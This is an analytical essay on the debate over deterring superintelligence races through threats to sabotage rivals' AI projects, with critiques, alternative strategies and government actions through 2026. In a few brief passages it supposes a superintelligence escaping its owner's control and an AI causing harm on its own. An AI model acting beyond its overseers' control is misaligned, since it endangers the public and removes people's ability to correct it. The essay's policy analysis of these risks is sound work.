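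A guaranteed punishment of 40, whether or not the sabotage worked, would lower the threshold to 0.5. Abecassis expects MAIM to need this sort of punishment, and he thinks it would be far more dangerous than denial. It would mean attacking targets other than the project, perhaps ones unrelated to AI, and the victim might well respond with war. It is also doubtful that punishment could be guaranteed because, as Mazarr observes, a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack may be able to prevent it.

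RAND's comparison slightly understates how well MAIM could deter, however. A state that gives up its bid for dominance may keep its ordinary AI services, while an attack on its datacenters might destroy those as well. If a successful attack also lost the state 30 in value from ordinary uses of AI, racing would be worth 90 − 130p, and the threshold would fall from 0.9 to about 0.69 with no separate punishment, which is still a high success rate for sabotage. Leaders also do not always follow expected values. Abecassis notes that a cautious government might decline a gamble with a positive expected value if it thought it would probably lose a huge investment.

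Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival who races regardless. The rival could see from mild attacks how alarmed other states were. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, would push it towards safer ones. The rival would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it hardened its projects and refused to talk, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions. In practice, Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect any state to keep racing in the face of such a response.

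The first three benefits are plausible, and none requires sabotage to succeed nine times in ten. The last is less convincing, because rivals can mistake ordinary security for hardening, and a government might harden its projects only because it had read about MAIM.

### Escalation

RAND's gravest warning, which Mazarr quotes, is that the two countries could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", each watching the other's progress with near paranoia. Arnold describes how this might lead to war. Each government expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it decides to attack first. The rival knows this and reasons the same way, so an attack could come long before either side had an AI project advanced enough to justify one.

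Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the problem to get worse as companies improve their security. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, a state that wants to stop a project can only use missiles, and it might fire them at the wrong datacenter.

A state can also deter sabotage of its datacenters by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja do not rebut this point, and they strengthen it by citing the American nuclear threat as proof that an ambiguous warning can keep rivals from attacking the power grid. If the nuclear threat protects the grid, it may well protect datacenters too, and a threat to sabotage them would then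 not be very credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja's general answer to fears of escalation is that the race itself causes the danger. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if no one had proposed MAIM. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that resisting such a bid is self-defence. They argue that MAIM would add an escalation ladder, inspections and regular talks to an already dangerous situation.

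Much of this reply is right. It would be unfair to compare MAIM with a world in which nobody is racing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, admit that they cannot tell whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. But the reply does not show that MAIM is safer than other ways of handling the same fears. It also assumes that the escalation ladder and the inspections will be in place, but until rivals agree on them, a government that adopts MAIM has the threats without most of that structure.

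### Whether states will notice and act

MAIM works only if a government recognises that its rival is about to become dominant and is willing to risk war over it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt both. Training AI is a normal commercial activity, while firing missiles at a datacenter is "beyond the pale", and people are slow to give up such assumptions. Leaders would need to be very confident that superintelligence brings dominance, and little in recent history supports that belief. From 2022 to 2025 AI improved at a manageable pace, with China only about six months behind. China could probably also steal American models to keep up. If China threatened an attack, Washington might think it was bluffing.

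Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the objection about the small gap by pointing to the recursion, which could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. On awareness of the stakes, they say that spies need little reason to watch a rival's AI projects, and cyber commands little reason to prepare attacks on them. They add that many American security analysts already understand the stakes and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts do not. They also argue that norms can change quickly, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

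They are persuasive about preparation, since an intelligence service can plan an operation without believing anything in particular about superintelligence. But political leaders would decide whether to carry it out, and they would have to accept the risk of a war because of a forecast. The alertness of analysts is little evidence of what those leaders would do. Deterrence also requires the other side to expect them to act. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it, the main parties "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work".

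### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work and find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM relies on preemption and so needs neither retaliation nor attribution (knowing who carried out an attack). The table compares the seven conditions with what preemption requires.

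| What makes MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Whether preemption needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing, because AI improves gradually | Yes, though the line can be somewhat vague |
| Clear warning of an attack | Missing, because developers may hide projects and outsiders may misjudge them | Yes, because rivals must find a project before it succeeds |
| Knowing who attacked | Missing | Not to stop a project, but needed to send a message |
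| Forces that survive a first strike | Uncertain | No, because the saboteur acts first |
| Retaliation that almost always succeeds | Uncertain | No, but sabotage has to succeed often |
| Weapons that stay under control | Uncertain | No, and fear of losing control is a reason to hold back |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing so far | Yes |

The reply therefore shows that some of the conditions are unnecessary, but not all of them. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. Wildeford and Delaney had partly misread the proposal, since they worried about tracing attacks carried out by AIs, and MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects. But an escalation ladder is a way of communicating, and an anonymous attack communicates very little. A project's owner has to know who is objecting, and to what, before it can back down, so the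 stable form of MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend requires attribution, although the crude form does not.

The victim of sabotage can also retaliate, even though the saboteur's plan does not depend on retaliation. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAD, a leader who was unsure whether missiles were on their way could wait, because the country's submarines would still be able to respond afterwards. Because MAIM does not rest on striking back, a leader who is unsure whether a rival has begun a recursion may lose the chance to act by waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja correctly point out that MAD survived for decades with several of its assumptions under strain. That offers some reassurance about the conditions MAIM only partly meets, but it does not remove the pressure to act early.

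### Hardening and the threat of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. This would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory. They call the strategy risky, but say it "isn't obviously riskier" than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation ladders.

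Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive, heavily hardened race would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. The reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay took hardening more seriously. That reader called the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and judged it plausible but destabilising.

The alternative has several of the difficulties that its authors find in MAIM. Few people would believe that Washington would start a war over a covertly slowed training run, so a rival could do its own salami slicing through repeated small acts of sabotage. Visible hardening could provoke an early attack, and concealment would make the false alarms Arnold describes more common. A project that nobody outside can stop is also especially dangerous if its owner loses control of it, a risk that Wildeford and Delaney themselves consider real.

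## Later estimates, rival strategies and the conduct of states, late 2025 to December 2026

In December 2025 Oscar Delaney, who had co-written one of the main critiques of MAIM, published a review of the debate with probabilities attached. Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China has to decide whether to attack. He breaks the argument into three premises:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
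- If so, China will attack, and the attacks will delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, but his first two premises already include a six-month delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is the chance that there is such a delay and the United States then gives in.

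Delaney treats the premises as "largely independent". They don't have to be independent for him to multiply their probabilities, as long as each number already takes the earlier premises into account, but it is not clear that his do. He says China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so an attack is most likely when Washington would back down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington is equally likely to back down or fight, and that Chinese intelligence can tell which. China attacks 80% of the time if Washington would back down and 40% of the time if it would fight. It then attacks 60% of the time overall, as in Delaney's estimate, but two thirds of its attacks make Washington back down, instead of the half that independence would imply.

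The estimate also leaves out the most successful outcome for MAIM, in which Washington expects an attack and so never enters the race, leaving no attack to count. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not assign it a probability. Raising all three credences by ten points would turn 25% into 39%, and lowering them by ten would turn it into 15%, so the figure is best read as a rough guide to where the doubts are.

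### Advice for people who disagree

Delaney leaves open whether MAIM is better than an American race, which he thinks depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how much one would mind sharing the future with China. He says someone who prefers MAIM should want remote datacenters, security that a leading state can still breach, and contingency plans for halting a rival's project. Someone who prefers a race should want hardened datacenters, training spread over many sites, and a credible threat of severe retaliation, along with commitments that persuade China it will not be crushed. He thinks both should support research on verification and on making AI safe.

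The awkward item on the first list is increasing China's awareness of the risks of a race. By Delaney's estimates, making China certain that it would be disempowered raises the chance of a successful MAIM from 25% to 36%, but it also raises the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, from about 17% to 24%. Anyone who informs Beijing to make deterrence work is also accepting that higher risk. The old worry about alerting governments is stronger here, because the briefing would be meant to make one of them afraid.

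### Whether China is afraid

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND had commissioned a set of papers on this kind of fear. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about where the danger comes from. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI would be more dangerous than its arrival, so a fast and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners. James Fearon argues that AGI will not make a reliable first strike possible against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such a strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its command systems off the internet.

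In his paper, Karl Mueller explains why a war could start even if Fearon is right. Leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may attack. But Mueller also doubts that Beijing must think this way. It might be content as a "fast follower", letting the Americans get to AGI first, stealing what it can and making better use of the technology. In that case, sabotage would damage the work it hoped to copy.

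The evidence from China fits this fairly well. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing along other lines, partly because of limits on their industry and partly because of government policy. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking find no sense of an approaching strategic defeat. Delaney's 70% is a forecast that this will change as AI improves. It may, but no such change was visible in 2026.

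Exercises offer some evidence of what would follow if it did. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to a newly developed AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader.

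How far such results can be trusted depends on the type of game. An article in War on the Rocks describes analytic wargames, which designers run many times with controlled variables to test a hypothesis. Without that repetition, a game can show which beliefs lead people to recommend force, but not how often a real government would use it. Still, the RAND result suggests that Delaney was right to put China's expectations first.

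### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, with AI becoming superhuman in some fields long before others. Discoveries will still have to be tested and factories built. No single moment would then give one country absolute dominance, and the greater danger would be a series of serious but separate incidents, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or an AI that causes harm on its own. Attacking another country's datacenters would do little about most of these.

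Mazarr's strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. First, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, adopt confidence-building measures and cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. Second, the United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and its ability to detect incidents and trace them. Third, it would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. The fourth part, which Mazarr considers the most important, is resilience. The AI industry would disperse, conceal and defend its facilities, and society at large would have better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for recovering from disasters, so that an attacker would expect the United States to survive and retaliate.

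Game theory gives the promise some support. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds in its models that the possibility of preemptive strikes worsens competition and instability, while growing shared risks can create conditions for cooperation. These results depend on the assumed payoffs, and a government that expects to win safely will assume different ones.

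Mazarr's four parts partly conflict. If both countries conceal and disperse their AI facilities, each will find it harder to gather the intelligence that the strategy also requires. Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect the hardening to alarm a rival. A promise not to attack does not remove that alarm, because it is easy to make and the rival can still see the hardened facilities by satellite. Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability, an idea he credits to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, as one way to reassure a rival.

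The biggest question is whether progress will be gradual. Mazarr admits that a single, profound threshold could change both governments' calculations. His promise would then have to hold when breaking it was most tempting. A race could also end badly without an attack. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first, so each has a reason to launch an unfinished system. Societal resilience might reduce the harm, but both governments would still have that reason to launch.

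### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious risk to American security. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military abilities that AI gives its adversaries, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

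This strategy has a practical advantage over MAIM. An American president following it would not need to know how close China was to superintelligence, or agree with China on a red line, because the preparations are the same in every case. But it does nothing to stop a dangerous project. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, or if the first-mover advantage turned out to be as large as Aschenbrenner thinks, the United States would have only its defences to rely on.

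Mueller's earlier paper shows how difficult those defences would be. A government pays for most of them in advance, and protecting only some of the AI industry may help little, since an attacker can target whatever is left unprotected. Some forms of sabotage also cost the attacker very little, so even a small chance of success could make them worth trying. The threat of retaliation could deter attacks that the defences would not stop, but not if the retaliation merely matches the damage. A country that is losing the race might give up its own AI projects to destroy the leader's, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. Threatening something worse brings back the problems of credibility and of identifying the attacker.

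Mueller draws a legal distinction that people debating MAIM often blur. A preemptive war, against an enemy who is about to strike, may be legal, but a preventive war, fought because fighting later looks worse, usually isn't. A missile strike on a rival's unfinished AI project would normally be preventive.

### Automated research and the red line

Hendrycks had proposed an intelligence recursion as the trigger for a response. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

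That falls short of a fully autonomous recursion. But the share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months and, as Wildeford and Delaney had predicted, there was no obvious moment for a rival to object.

Choosing a percentage would be hard too, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose AI did its share of the research instantly while people did the rest at their old pace. With a share of 26%, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A share of 80% would make it five times as fast, 90% ten times and 95% twenty times. States would therefore risk war over a small gain in speed if they set the red line at 30%, and might have little time to react if they set it at 90%. The real effect could be smaller, because experiments need chips and AI-led work takes time. It could also be larger, because AIs may do research that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

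The evidence on visibility is more favorable to MAIM. Anthropic published the figure, so Chinese analysts could learn without spying that AI research was becoming automated. But a company that feared sabotage could stop publishing, and inspectors would need a measure that did not depend on the developer's own models.

### What governments did

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted MAIM or publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project. Covert threats would leave no public record, so a state could still be preparing such attacks. The closest American equivalent is a report by Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a think tank, which recommends that the government run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes thinks Washington should consider military strikes on Chinese datacenters, even preventive ones, if a surprise breakthrough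 brought China close to AGI. The report also recommends preparing to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which would narrow the gap without destroying anything.

The United States did not start a project to build superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* had warned against. The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but directed the Department of Energy to combine supercomputers and federal data into an AI platform for scientific research. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in December. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.

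Deterrence does not explain this, since nobody had made a threat. The paper's main prediction also remains untested. Private companies continued the race, and Beijing has not said whether a superintelligence owned by an American company would alarm it any less than one owned by the American government.

US chip policy moved partly away from the paper's nonproliferation plan. The Biden administration had imposed broad controls on exports to China in October 2022, as Transformer recounts. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. In September 2026 CNAS (2026) still treated whether and how far to restrict China's access to advanced chips as an open question. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories trail American ones because they lack computing power, and that they have stayed close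 by using loopholes in the export rules and training on the outputs of American models. If so, looser controls would help China keep up, which would weaken America's position but also give China less reason to resort to sabotage.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged the release of open-weight models. In November 2026, according to The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted more American open-weight models. They were worried about dependence on China, whereas the ban proposed in "Superintelligence Strategy" was meant to keep expert-level virology away from terrorists, whichever country the model came from.

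### Talks without threats

Chinese officials have talked about AI mostly in terms of development, shared risk and human control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a Chinese five-year plan that calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and a 2021 position paper that warned military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. That warning was about AI in weapons and command systems, not an American monopoly on superintelligence.

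In June 2026 Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". China added in its account of the meeting that AI "must be kept under human control".

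Lonergan classifies these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and meant to reduce secrecy and accidents. They include no verification or enforcement and do not limit what either country may build. As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

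The two governments entered talks without a public threat, which counts a little in favour of Mazarr's approach. But they did not agree to inspections, which Hendrycks and Khoja had hoped the threat of sabotage would secure. The channel could still be useful to either strategy, because a government that suffers an unexplained failure in a datacenter could contact the other before deciding that it was under attack.

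### Datacenters in the Iran war

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with missiles and drones. Wildeford and Delaney had called firing missiles at a datacenter "beyond the pale", but it no longer is, at least in wartime.

These were not maiming attacks, however, because Iran was already at war and nothing suggests that it was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Mueller had noted that AI facilities might be attacked in conflicts with other causes, such as a war over Taiwan. Delaney likewise thought that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. The Iranian strikes support that narrower point, but they provide little evidence about whether China would attack a nuclear-armed United States in peacetime on the basis of a forecast.

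### The authors after the paper

Wang left Scale AI in June 2025 to join Meta, which put him in charge of its new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the goal as "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which is different from one state's monopoly. Even so, Wang had helped write a warning about how a rival might react to a race for superintelligence, and he was now leading a company's effort to build it. *Superintelligence Strategy* allows companies to go on improving AI and objects to an uncontrolled recursion, so the job does not contradict the paper outright, but it shows that the paper offers little to restrain a company that is competing with other companies.

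Schmidt moved in another direction, arguing with Selina Xu in the New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with superhuman AI and that China was doing better at putting existing AI to use. Their argument is close to the paper's advice on competitiveness and to a view Mazarr attributes to Chinese experts, that applying AI matters as much as the models' capability. Hendrycks has done more than Schmidt or Wang to defend MAIM itself, in the reply he wrote with Khoja.
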